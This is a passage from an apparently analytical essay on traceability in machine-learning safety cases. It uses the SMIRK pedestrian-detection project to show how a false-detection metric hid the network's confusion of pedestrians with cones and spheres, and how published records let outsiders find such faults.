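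SMIRK's network had a similar fault. In its simulated training images, the only objects on the road were pedestrians. Borg and colleagues had to add images of cylinders before the network could distinguish pedestrians from simple shapes. One of their data requirements called for negative examples, but they note that the background of ordinary images usually satisfies it, so they could have marked this requirement as met without adding the cylinders.

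The cylinders only partly fixed the fault. In the developers' tests, the network alone made 711 false detections in 139,526 images, a rate of 0.5 per cent. But only 1,000 of those images came from runs with a cone or a sphere, and the published counts imply that 688 of the false detections were among them. The network therefore made a false detection in roughly two thirds of these images. Even if it had done so in all of them, the overall rate would have been 0.7 per cent. In the later verification with cubes and pyramids, the network made a false detection in about 46 per cent of the corresponding images.

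The finished system passed because the monitor rejected all these shapes. The safety case therefore accepted a network that was poor at telling a person from a cone, which supports the objection. The developers knew that the network missed its target for false detections and relied on the monitor to correct this, but the way they calculated the false detection rate made the fault look small.

The same case also supports the usual reply that records make faults easier to find. An outsider can discover the problems with the cones, the construction worker and the 99 per cent requirement from the published documents, without running the network or examining its weights. By contrast, even the pneumonia network's developers in the 1990s could not say what else it had learned.

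Records also make repairs easier to check. Someone could add construction workers to SMIRK's training data, retrain the network and the monitor, and repeat the same runs. However, Hawkins and colleagues warn that a model can learn to handle a failed example without becoming robust to the wider class of failures. They therefore want developers to have no information about the verification data. SMIRK has already used all eight of its figures, so a convincing test of the repair would need new ones.

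These benefits depend on someone reading the records critically, and outsiders can seldom read them. Tesla asked regulators to keep many of its answers permanently confidential, and Aravantinos and Diehl note that a record of trial and error could reveal a supplier's production secrets. Even in the SMIRK project, companies were so worried about liability that the developers largely removed the records of which partner had contributed what. SMIRK has never been used on a real road, so it offers no evidence on whether better records prevent accidents.

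Traceability can deal with a wrong cause more directly if developers write a requirement that tests for the cause they suspect. SMIRK's tests with basic shapes are a simple intervention, since they replace the pedestrian with another object and check whether the output changes. A limit on the share of cones and spheres that the network itself accepts as pedestrians would have exposed the fault much more clearly than a limit on false detections per image. A comparable requirement for an X-ray network would be that swapping the text markers between two images must not change the diagnosis.
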